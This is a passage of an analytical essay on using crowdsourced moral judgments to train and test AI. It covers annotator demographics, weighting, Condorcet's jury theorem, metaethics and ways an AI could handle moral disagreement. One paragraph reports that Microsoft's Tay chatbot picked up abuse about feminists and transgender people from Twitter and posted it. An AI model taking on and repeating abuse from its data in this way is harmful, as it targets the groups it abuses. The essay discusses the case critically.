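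Davani and colleagues end the earlier paper by suggesting that developers align AI with people's moral foundations instead of focusing mainly on demographics. Their results support recording people's moral concerns along with where they live, but not replacing one with the other. The results are about offensiveness, which Davani and colleagues treat as a moral judgment. Moral concerns might explain more of the variation in answers about whether somebody did wrong than in judgments of offensiveness.

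### Demographic differences in a matched American sample

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) looked for group differences within one country. Its dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people whom Prolific selected to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments, from 1 to 5. In another, 506 rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails on a similar scale. The table gives the estimated difference in points between groups rating the same text.

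| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators compared with White | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| College degree compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15 |

Education seemed to matter for ratings of politeness but not of offensiveness. The quotas did not cover education, so the same pool of annotators could be well matched for judging offensiveness but badly matched for judging politeness.

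Pei and Jurgens report most of the larger differences as statistically significant, but their regression overstates the certainty. It allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher than others, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as if 50 people had given them. If a share ρ of the variance comes from individuals and each gives *m* ratings, the standard errors for traits such as age should be larger by a factor of

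√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 50 ratings each and a ρ of 0.4, close to the figure from the 21-country study, the factor is about 4.5. The published difference in offensiveness ratings for people in their early sixties, more than six standard errors from zero, would then be only 1.4 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. The education effect on politeness would still be about two standard errors from zero. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) made this kind of correction for tweet labels and found no significant effect of gender after allowing for variation among annotators and tweets.

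White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original offensiveness scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably mostly White. But group size also affects these correlations, as it did for the volunteers in *NLPositionality*. A matched US sample would give each comment roughly six ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.29, the agreement that Pei and Jurgens measured, Black annotators' correlation would be about 0.42 even if they agreed with the original scores as well as White annotators did.

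### Predicting one person's labels

If demographics shape labels, knowing an individual annotator's demographics should help predict their answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 5,002 annotators from the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

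One study compared three models. The first had a separate component for each annotator. The second added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The third had the same structure as the second but assigned people to groups at random. For women's labels, the three models had F1 scores of 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Using the real demographic groups did not significantly improve performance for any trait.

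This experiment shows that demographics add little once a model has seen how a person labels. Quotas and weights, however, are used to represent people who have never labelled anything. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) covered that case in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets that included POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the annotator.

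Demographics improved predictions for annotators who appeared in the training data, but ID numbers improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement from demographics for familiar annotators came mainly from people with unusual combinations of traits. When only one annotator has a particular combination, it identifies that person, so the model learns that person's habits instead of anything about the group.

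POPQUORN's ratings therefore support the findings that groups differ on average and that group membership barely helps to predict a person's answer. Both can be true because most of the variation lies within the groups. Suppose that, in the example of the mother who reads her son's messages, 60% of group A and 50% of group B called her conduct "wrong", instead of 80% and 30%. With 1,000 people from each group, the ten-point gap would be more than four standard errors, so researchers could be confident that the groups differ. But someone guessing a stranger's answer would guess no more accurately if they knew the stranger's group.

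| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A answering "wrong" | 80% | 60% |
| Group B answering "wrong" | 30% | 50% |
| Whole population, half from each group | 55% | 55% |
| Share of the variance between groups | 25% | 1% |
| Correct guesses without knowing the group | 55% | 55% |
| Correct guesses knowing the group | 75% | 55% |

For two groups of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the gap. For the narrow gap, this is 0.05² = 0.0025, out of a total variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

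Weighting is still valid when demographics predict answers only weakly. With the narrow gap, a pool that is 80% group A would give 58%, and weighting would correctly lower this to 55% if the recruits were typical of their groups. But that corrects only three points, and 99% of the variance is within the groups. If people who approve of the mother are more willing to join the pool, they can be overrepresented in both groups even when every demographic total is right. In Meng's formula, the error from self-selection is proportional to the spread of people's answers, which is almost as large within each group here as in the whole population.

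### Moral profiles among students, activists and researchers

Demographic quotas would be more useful if people's moral outlook closely followed their age and gender. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a small study of "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities whose behavior people consider wrong. The 57 volunteers were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. They completed an older, 30-item version of the moral foundations questionnaire and rated YouTube comments about six celebrities from 1 ("totally acceptable") to 4 ("totally unacceptable").

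Lo and colleagues found no significant correlation between the volunteers' moral scores and their gender, age or role. But with 57 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. The volunteers were also mostly young, white and Italian, and this lack of variety makes any link between demographics and moral scores harder to detect.

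Lo and colleagues then sorted the volunteers into two clusters, the smaller of which scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. It contained 11 of the 30 students but only two of the 17 activists. If role and outlook were unrelated, two or fewer activists would fall in that cluster about 7% of the time, so this is only a hint that activists differ. A difference would not be surprising, since activism, unlike age, is something people choose partly because of their values.

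The next table gives the average unacceptability ratings of the two clusters and of men and women.

| Comments about | Lower on loyalty, authority and purity | Higher on loyalty, authority and purity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
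| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

Women gave higher ratings than men for five of the six celebrities. The moral clusters differed in one direction for four celebrities and in the opposite direction for two, and these differences cancelled out in the overall averages. A developer who compared only those averages would conclude that moral outlook made no difference.

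Lo and colleagues conclude that moral profile appears to drive disagreement more than gender or role does. The averages give little support for this ranking, because the typical gap per celebrity is 0.12 points both between the clusters and between men and women. However, the averages do suggest that moral outlook has effects that gender does not capture, and that these effects vary by case.

### Modelling annotators one at a time

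A developer could also ignore groups and learn each annotator's habits directly. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this for the 23 trained annotators who labeled a collection of 35,108 tweets. The annotators had marked which of five moral foundations each tweet expressed and whether it expressed its virtue or its vice, such as care or harm.

A standard model, which predicts the same label for every annotator, had an average F1 score of 62.6 on individual annotators' labels. Adding a component for each annotator raised this to 72.8. A much simpler version, which adjusted only for each annotator's general leaning towards "virtue", "vice" or "absent", reached 66.8. About four points of the ten-point gain may therefore come from habits such as how readily someone sees moral content in a tweet. These habits varied by subject. Two annotators leaned the same way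 on Care but in opposite directions on Fairness, so a single scale from strict to lenient would not describe them.

These labels record how people interpreted a tweet, not whether they shared its moral view. The study also can't show whether the habits follow demographics, because Ren and colleagues did not have access to the backgrounds, politics and moral questionnaire answers that the collection's creators had recorded for the annotators.

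Even a perfect model of 23 people would not show how common each outlook is in a population. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the model with the most detailed individual components was the worst at predicting the aggregated label. Many annotators had not labelled tweets on the same topics, so the average relied on guesses about how they would judge topics they had not seen. A developer who wants to describe a population's views still has to decide which annotator traits to match to that population.

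### What to match instead

Politics, religion and moral attitudes are plausible candidates, because each could affect both who takes part and how people answer. Suppose groups A and B have identical views. In each group, half the people put a teenager's privacy first, and 90% of them call the mother's conduct "wrong". The other half put parental authority first, and 20% of them call it "wrong". The population's figure is again 55%. If 70% of the annotators in each group put privacy first, 69% of all the annotators will call the conduct "wrong", and weighting by group won't change that figure. Weighting the two attitudes equally would restore 55%, if the annotators were typical of people who share their attitude.

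Some evidence suggests that annotators' attitudes matter more than their demographics. Davani and colleagues cite 2022 research by Sap and colleagues in which annotators' beliefs about racism and free speech affected what they considered toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. However, *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis of eight datasets found that political leaning explained only a limited part of the differences among annotators, even combined with age, gender, location, income and education. Adding political traits did help in the Pew Research Center's opt-in samples.

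The practical obstacle to matching is getting data about the population. A census provides the shares to match for age and sex. Election results show how people voted but leave out everyone who did not. Some censuses ask about religion, but where they don't, a developer would have to rely on a large survey.

A benchmark for moral attitudes would require a probability sample of the population to answer the same questions as the annotators. The scores from the 21-country study can't provide this benchmark because they come from English speakers on an online panel. Davani and colleagues mention the World Values Survey, which relies mostly on probability sampling, as another way to measure values. A developer could ask annotators a few of its questions, word for word, and weight the pool so that its answers match the national ones.

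Two technical problems would remain. First, splitting each of the six moral foundations into high and low scores gives 64 combinations, and adding two sexes and five age bands gives 640, which is too many for post-stratification, so a developer would need to use raking instead. Second, the survey's interviewers question people face to face, while annotators answer alone on a screen. People may give more respectable answers to an interviewer, and a developer who weighted the annotators to match the survey would then be treating an effect of the setting as a difference in values.

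Matching works best on a survey question close to the item, but the closer the question, the less likely it is that anyone has asked the population about it. If a national survey had asked whether parents may read their children's messages, the developer could use that result instead of annotators for the mother's case. A broader question about whether children should learn obedience is a more realistic basis for weighting that item, but it might not help much with an item about euthanasia.

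## Whether the frequency of an opinion is evidence of moral truth

A perfect survey might show that 55% of a country's adults think the mother was wrong to read her son's messages. A developer would still need a reason to think the majority is right before concluding that she did wrong.

### Mistaken majorities

The moral philosopher John Harris objected to the Moral Machine on the grounds that "majorities are not necessarily right" (quoted in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*). He compared the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. As a historical example, he alluded to Hitler's popularity, but this is not the clearest case because the Nazis never won a majority in a free national election.

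Attitudes to interracial marriage make a better example. Polls in the 1950s found that the great majority of Americans disapproved of marriages between Black and white people, and recent polls find that the great majority approve. The objection then has four steps:

1. Most Americans in the 1950s thought such marriages were wrong, and most Americans today think they are not.
2. Both majorities answered the same question, and it has one correct answer.
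3. At least one of the majorities was therefore mistaken.
4. So the fact that most people believe something is wrong does not guarantee that it is.

The argument doesn't depend on which majority was mistaken, so it doesn't require taking today's opinion as the standard. Its second step is the most open to challenge, and some moral relativists reject it.

Majorities can also hold contradictory views at the same time. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) warns that a population's combined moral judgments are likely to be inconsistent. For example, three people might all accept that the mother did wrong if and only if she seriously invaded her son's privacy and had no good reason to.

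| | Serious invasion of privacy? | No good reason? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent with the rule that all three accept, but the majority's answers together contradict it, so at least one popular opinion must be false. A developer who collected a majority label for each question separately would have this contradiction in the dataset.

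Frequency therefore doesn't guarantee truth, but it could still be evidence of it, just as a reading from a thermometer that is sometimes wrong is still evidence of the temperature. Paulo and colleagues similarly reply to Harris that majorities can be wrong without usually being wrong, and that individual judges, including moral philosophers, make mistakes too.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The strongest argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one correct answer and each person has the same probability *p* of getting it right. Suppose also that their answers are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A majority of three people is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

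*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%, so the group does better than any of its members. For larger groups, we likewise calculate the probability of each number of correct answers that makes up a majority, then add the probabilities.

| Number of people | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | If *p* = 0.51 | If *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
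| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |

Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Jury Theorems*, describe jury theorems as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make correct decisions. They also call both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial. Some later theorems imply that a small group can be best, or that even an enormous one can be wrong.

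The same assumptions also determine how strongly a particular split supports a verdict. If the mother did wrong, each "wrong" answer had a probability of *p* and each "not wrong" answer a probability of 1 − *p*. If she did not, the probabilities are the other way round. When *a* people answer "wrong" and *b* people answer "not wrong", the odds that she did wrong are multiplied by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

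With *p* at 0.6, the original seven-to-three split multiplies the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5. A split of 55 to 45 among 100 people multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The narrower split is stronger evidence because the formula depends on the difference in votes, not the percentage. A soft label that records only percentages would omit that difference.

In a country of 100 million adults, a 55% majority leads by ten million votes, so the formula would make it almost certain that the mother did wrong. A survey that split the country almost in half shouldn't make anyone that confident, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

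### Whether people are right more often than not

A majority is reliable only if *p* is above one half. If it is below that, collecting more opinions makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as the last column of the table shows.

We can't tell from the survey which situation we are in. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right on every question, every large survey would divide about 60 to 40. Real questions produce everything from near-unanimity to an even split, so people must be more reliable on some than on others. We would see a 55% majority saying the mother did wrong if she did and people had a 55% chance of being right, but also if she didn't and they had a 45% chance of being right.

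Talat and colleagues point out that moral judgments have no independent check, and this applies to individuals as well as crowds. A panel of respected ethicists could list the answers they consider correct, but we would then need a reason to trust the ethicists.

It isn't clear that training helps. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to the order and framing of cases. The study tested whether judgments were consistent, not whether they were correct. If someone gives opposite answers to the same question because of where it appears in a questionnaire, one answer must be wrong, but consistent answers may all be wrong too.

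Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, also raises the concern that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics. This concern is greater for theories than for particular cases. People with mistaken ideas about motion can still catch a ball, and people with no coherent theory of privacy might still judge the mother correctly. But people seldom find out that a moral judgment was mistaken as clearly as they do when they drop a ball.

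Other people's opinions may still be a reason for humility. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) discusses the conciliatory view, which holds that we must revise a judgment when we find that an epistemic peer disagrees, meaning someone we should consider as good a judge of the matter as we are. A reader who was certain that the mother did wrong might then become less certain on learning that 45% of the country disagrees. But the reader first has to decide how many of those people are peers. Counting only people who usually share the reader's moral views would exclude most of the disagreement, and there is no neutral alternative.

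### Shared upbringing

Condorcet's other assumption was that people make their mistakes independently. People who grew up with the same schools, religion, laws and newspapers will tend to make the same moral mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's answers is ρ, the average of *n* answers contains about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 opinions are worth 1,000/100.9, or about ten. As *n* grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so the opinions of 100 million people would also be worth about ten. This is the same calculation that reduces the value of many ratings from a single annotator, except that here the common source is a culture instead of a person.

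Suppose a society's upbringing gives each person a 69% chance of being right on three-quarters of moral questions and a 33% chance on the rest. Each person is then right 60% of the time on average (0.75 × 69% + 0.25 × 33%), and the correlation between two people's answers is about 0.1.

The majority of a large group will be right on nearly all of the first group of questions and wrong on nearly all of the others, so it will be right about 75% of the time. Surveying the entire population would not improve on the result from 101 people. Without the correlation, the majority of 101 people who were each right 60% of the time would have been right 98% of the time.

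In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence is in basic tension with competence, the requirement that people be right more often than wrong. In the example, people's mistakes are independent within each group of questions, but on a quarter of the questions people are more likely to be wrong than right. Across all the questions, people are competent, but their mistakes are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the near-infallibility of huge groups results from unjustified assumptions, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim holds in the example too, since the majority's success rate rises from 60% to 75%.

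A majority opinion is also weaker evidence of moral truth when it comes from a shared upbringing. If everyone learned from childhood that interracial marriage was wrong, their agreement would mostly reflect what they had been taught. Agreement between societies with little contact would be better evidence, because a shared upbringing would be a less likely explanation. Annotators from one platform in one country can't provide such evidence, but a dataset that covers many countries could, if its annotators had not all absorbed the same English-language media. Even then, societies could share a bias from human nature or from similar interests, such as men's interest in keeping power over women.

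### How the answer depends on metaethics

The theorem applies only to questions that have an objectively correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption. Whether moral questions have such answers is a matter for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The same 55% plays a very different role in each of the main metaethical positions.

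| Position | What would make "she did wrong" true | What the 55% contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A moral fact that doesn't depend on opinion | Evidence, if people are reliable judges |
| Cultural relativism | The norms of the relevant society | Part of what settles the question |
| Constructivism | What people would accept under ideal conditions | A clue to their idealised views |
| Emotivism | Nothing, since the claim expresses a feeling | A count of attitudes |
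| Error theory | Nothing, since there are no moral facts | A count of beliefs |

For a realist, public opinion is at most evidence of moral truth, and its strength depends on whether people judge competently and independently, which is doubtful. Public opinion could still help test a moral theory. Paulo and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice. A theory that contradicted nearly everyone's view of nearly every case would need a very good explanation of why so many people were mistaken.

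A cultural relativist believes that moral judgments are true or false relative to a society's beliefs and practices. Paulo and colleagues note that this position would be easier to combine with giving public preferences some moral weight. On this view, public opinion is part of what makes a moral judgment true, as well as evidence for it. Opinion is only part because a society's norms also include its laws, customs and traditions. If 55% disapprove of the mother and 45% do not, the society may not have a settled norm about parents and private messages.

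If relativism is true, the choice of sample can determine which moral standard is applied. In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B call the mother's conduct wrong. If the groups are separate societies, her conduct may be wrong if she belongs to A but not if she belongs to B. If they form one society, its norms depend on both groups. The annotator pool's figure of 70% describes neither group nor the country, so a developer who relied on it would not be using the norms of any real society. A realist would call the skewed pool poor evidence of moral truth, but for a relativist, relying on it could mean applying the wrong moral standard.

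Relativists can also answer the argument about interracial marriage by saying that Americans in the 1950s and Americans today belong to societies with different norms, so both majorities could be right about their own. In *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, Tersman (2026) describes a related reply for individuals, in which two speakers who seem to disagree mean different things by their moral words and so don't contradict each other. If relativism implied that interracial marriages really were wrong in the 1950s, many people would count that against it. A relativist might avoid this implication by arguing that the disapproval conflicted with deeper American norms about equality, but then the majority could be mistaken about its own society's morality, and counting opinions would no longer be enough to establish what that morality is.

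Constructivists hold that moral truths are the product of some procedure, often an agreement that people would reach under suitable conditions. Robinson discusses John Rawls's well-known version, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. On this view, raw opinion doesn't count directly, since real people know whether they are parents or teenagers. The developer would want to know what people would think of the mother without that knowledge.

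No ordinary survey measures what idealised people would choose. Giving people information and time to talk may bring their answers closer to the ideal, but the resulting changes are hard to judge. When Munir and colleagues had annotators reflect on their own experiences first, the annotators rated more posts as clearly harmful. A constructivist would need to decide whether reflecting on personal experience improves a judgment or makes it less impartial. Robinson adds that people can disagree about what idealised people would choose and about how much their choice should matter. For example, self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians might choose cars that minimise total harm, even if most real people want a car that protects its passengers.

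Disagreement alone doesn't settle which of these positions is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have often used moral disagreement to argue against realism, but have also used it to argue for realism. A 55–45 split could reflect a difficult moral fact, an unsettled norm or a clash of feelings. Developers who assume one of these explanations aren't getting it from the data.

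### Benchmarks without an answer key

Developers assume that the frequency of an opinion is evidence of moral truth when they use people's labels to test whether a model is ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that this kind of test is impossible. A benchmark is a dataset combined with a way of scoring models on it. If the dataset is the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions, the score measures how closely a car's choices match the average preferences of visitors to a website. Anyone who concludes that a car with a higher score is more ethical is deriving an "ought" from an "is".

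LaCroix and Luccioni also object to using moral dilemmas. Philosophers designed these dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, so they are not supposed to have an agreed right answer. Manufacturers also have reasons to prefer some answers. People might not buy a car that would crash into a barrier and kill its passenger, even if that were the right thing to do, so the company would profit from a standard that always put passengers first. It could then advertise a high score on that standard as proof that the car was ethical.

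LaCroix and Luccioni's central argument is that a benchmark for ethics requires correct answers, so researchers who build one are making a metaethical assumption that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Many philosophers deny this. If moral claims only express feelings, or if there are no moral facts, the benchmark measures something else, such as agreement with people's attitudes. LaCroix and Luccioni object to researchers taking moral realism for granted, but they don't try to show that it is false.

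This supports a weaker conclusion than impossibility. If realism is an open question, so is whether correct answers exist, and at most it follows that nobody is entitled to assume they do. LaCroix and Luccioni separately argue that even if moral facts exist, a system in the real world will meet rare, high-stakes situations that no dataset covers. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, whereas a self-driving car can kill someone. But tests of braking and steering have the same problem. It is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, but the score can still be informative about the situations the test covers.

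"Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics" recommends talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to specify whose values they mean. A test of how well a model predicts American adults' moral opinions has correct answers, because the opinions those adults hold determine them.

The practice they criticise is common. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdsourced labels or expert opinions, and only ten assessed whether a judgment was within the range of reasonable answers. Snoswell and colleagues mention Talat and colleagues' complaint that crowd workers don't represent the people affected, but consider the lack of a moral ground truth a more basic problem, since reasonable people can disagree about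 most complex moral questions.

They make an exception for extreme cases. In other cases, they propose that researchers check whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. A model could pass this test whether it defended the mother or criticised her. But somebody still has to decide which verdicts are unreasonable. The label distribution might help by revealing a view that researchers had overlooked, but it can't determine which verdicts are unreasonable. In the 1950s, few people approved of interracial marriage, and many would have considered that approval unreasonable.

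### Luck in the training data

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, applies a similar concern to training. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. It soon began posting abuse about feminists and transgender people, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Olson argues that any system that learns its norms entirely from data, Delphi included, has the same weakness. Such a system learns bad norms as readily as good ones, so when it gets a moral question right, it is because its data happened to be good.

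Olson calls this epistemic luck, a philosopher's term for reaching a true belief by chance. He accepts that a system has to learn conventions, such as wearing a suit to a business meeting, from the people around it. For basic moral norms, he wants abstract principles that the data can't override. A system that read a hateful message would then record it as evidence of what some people believe without adopting the belief.

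He also proposes a way to test for dependence on luck, based on a questionnaire that psychologists use to study whether children distinguish morality from convention:

1. Train the system on situations with their correct labels.
2. Ask it which actions are permissible and why.
3. Train it again on the same situations with the labels reversed, along with invented exceptions, such as that harming people is allowed in a coffee shop.
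4. Ask the questions again. Its answers about conventions should change, and its answers about morality should not.

This would distinguish a system that copies its data from one with firm commitments, but it measures how firm the commitments are, not whether they are correct. A system with a built-in principle that interracial marriage is wrong would also refuse to change its answer. The researchers also have to decide beforehand which norms are moral and which are conventional. Olson's example of a conventional violation is a boy entering a girls' bathroom, but many people on both sides of current bathroom disputes consider it a moral matter.

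The main problem, which Olson recognises, is that the system would depend on the opinions of the designers who write its guard rails instead of those of the public. He replies that the principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society's outlook, though he thinks the objection deserves more work. He also describes them as norms that humans collectively agree on. Near-universal agreement is then part of the reason for trusting a principle, so the frequency of an opinion again counts as evidence. Agreement across many societies is better evidence than a majority on one platform, but it is still evidence from opinion and raises the same doubts about competence and shared bias.

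### Three ways for an AI system to handle disagreement

A system may have to act before anyone resolves these questions. Robinson asks how an all-purpose "AI Decider" should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality. She compares this with two easier cases. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their beliefs are evidence about a fact, and the system should try to find out who is right. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and the system should look for a fair compromise. A moral disagreement could require either approach, or a third in which the system simply applies a moral principle.

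In the mother's case, the three approaches would use the 55% differently:

- **A moral solution** applies a moral theory or principle, such as a teenager's right to privacy. The system could ignore the 55% altogether. Developers could choose the theory they believe, look for principles that everyone accepts, or ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions.
- **A compromise solution** treats the 55% as votes, or as interests to balance. It aims for an outcome that is fair to people on both sides, whoever is right about the mother.
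- **An epistemic solution** treats the 55% as evidence about whether reading the messages is wrong. The system might assign probabilities to the competing moral views, or look for the most coherent view that preserves as many of people's judgments as possible.

Compromise and epistemic solutions can recommend opposite actions from the same distribution. Suppose another mother asks the system whether to read her son's messages. A majority vote would tell her not to. An epistemic system might take 0.55 as the probability that reading them is wrong and then choose the option with the smaller expected moral loss. Say that reading them is a loss of 10 if it is wrong and no loss otherwise, while leaving them unread is a loss of 20 if she ought to have protected her son and no loss otherwise. The expected losses are then

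reading: 0.55 × 10 = 5.5

not reading: 0.45 × 20 = 9

and the system would tell her to read them. Changing the 20 to a 10 would reverse the advice, but nothing in the survey tells the developer which number to use. Nor does the survey justify using 0.55 as the probability. With Condorcet's assumptions, the same survey would push the probability close to 1, and with people who are usually wrong, it would push it close to 0.

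Robinson finds moral solutions weaker than compromise or epistemic ones, because designers either impose a theory that others reject or depend on agreement that often doesn't exist. She finds neither of the other two better in general. Compromises aren't necessarily easier for people to accept, since an epistemic method can also give everyone an equal say, and neither can guarantee acceptance. Both might also avoid taking one theory to an extreme, such as filling the world with as many people as possible to maximise total well-being. A compromise system would answer to public opinion, and an epistemic system could give weight to many people's views.

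Robinson also considers two arguments that doubt about the existence of moral facts favors one side, and rejects both. The first is that compromise solutions are the neutral choice because they don't require moral facts. The second favors epistemic solutions, on the grounds that if there are no moral facts, nothing is morally lost by acting as if there were. She replies that even if there are moral facts, one of them might be that people should settle their disagreements by a fair compromise. She allows that if there are none, compromise might be the only solution that makes sense.

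She proposes choosing the design with the least moral risk, meaning how likely it is to get things morally wrong and how bad the result would be. Designers can't avoid this risk by leaving everything to the public. If people disagree about whether the law should require seat belts, the system could hold a vote, but people may also disagree about whether voting is the right way to decide. The system could hold another vote about that, or weigh the evidence for different methods, but its designers have to choose some method to start with.

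Which method is less risky depends heavily on the quality of the information. In Robinson's healthcare example, inferring the public's preferences from their Amazon purchases and then combining them could be much riskier than consulting moral philosophers about a right to free care. With better information about the public and worse information from the philosophers, consulting the philosophers could be riskier. The earlier problems of sampling and wording therefore matter for both approaches, since a skewed pool gives a compromise system the wrong votes and an epistemic system poor evidence.

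The proposal's weakness is that comparing moral risks requires moral judgments. Someone confident that privacy is a basic right will think it very risky to let a majority decide about it, while someone confident in democracy will see more risk in overruling the majority. Robinson acknowledges that her approach leaves open how to identify and weigh these risks, but it does give supporters of all three solutions a question they can discuss.

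Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about methods that combine people's opinions. Developers often adopt these methods to avoid taking sides in moral philosophy, but they still have to decide who gets a say, how to measure people's judgments and how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik argue that each of these decisions is a moral one. Collecting opinions moves the moral choices to a different stage of the design, where they can be harder to see. For example, the system will criticise the mother if it calls an action wrong when half the public disapproves, but not if it requires two-thirds.

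### Public opinion as advice to policymakers

In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team reject the idea that whatever is popular is right. They propose adding large online studies to opinion polls and public consultations so that policymakers know more about what citizens think, but they don't want the results turned directly into policy or code. They acknowledge that their participants were self-selected and that the scenarios leave out much of what matters in real accidents, including uncertainty about the outcome.

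This defence doesn't require public opinion to be evidence of moral truth. A government that rejects a popular view still has to explain its decision, and can do so better if it knows how many people will object and why. Citizens may also have a right to be heard, whether or not they are good judges of the question. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, who regretted that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

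The team goes further when it suggests that public opinion could help policymakers choose between two of the German commission's recommendations, which the team considers contradictory. The commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Using public opinion to help set the rule requires an argument that the public is likely to be right or that it has the authority to decide. The argument that the public has the authority to decide is more promising in a democracy because it doesn't depend on anyone's moral competence, but that authority needs limits. Paulo and colleagues point out that if 70% of a population is elderly, a vote on whether cars should save the old or the young may simply favor the larger group. They argue that we must be able to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for bad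 reasons.

Some of the Moral Machine's creators also helped design the voting-based system that would let a car choose whom to save by averaging participants' preferences. LaCroix and Luccioni cite that system as evidence that the project did not remain purely descriptive. The system could use the same data as the advice to policymakers, but it needs a much stronger justification because no official could reject the public's preferences before the car acted on them.

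Even if the data serve only as advice, they have to describe public opinion accurately. The Moral Machine team's main example of a conflict between the public and the experts is the German commission's rule against discrimination by age. If Bigman and Gray's finding that most people prefer equal treatment is more accurate, a minister who relied on the Moral Machine would expect a public backlash against a rule that most people support.
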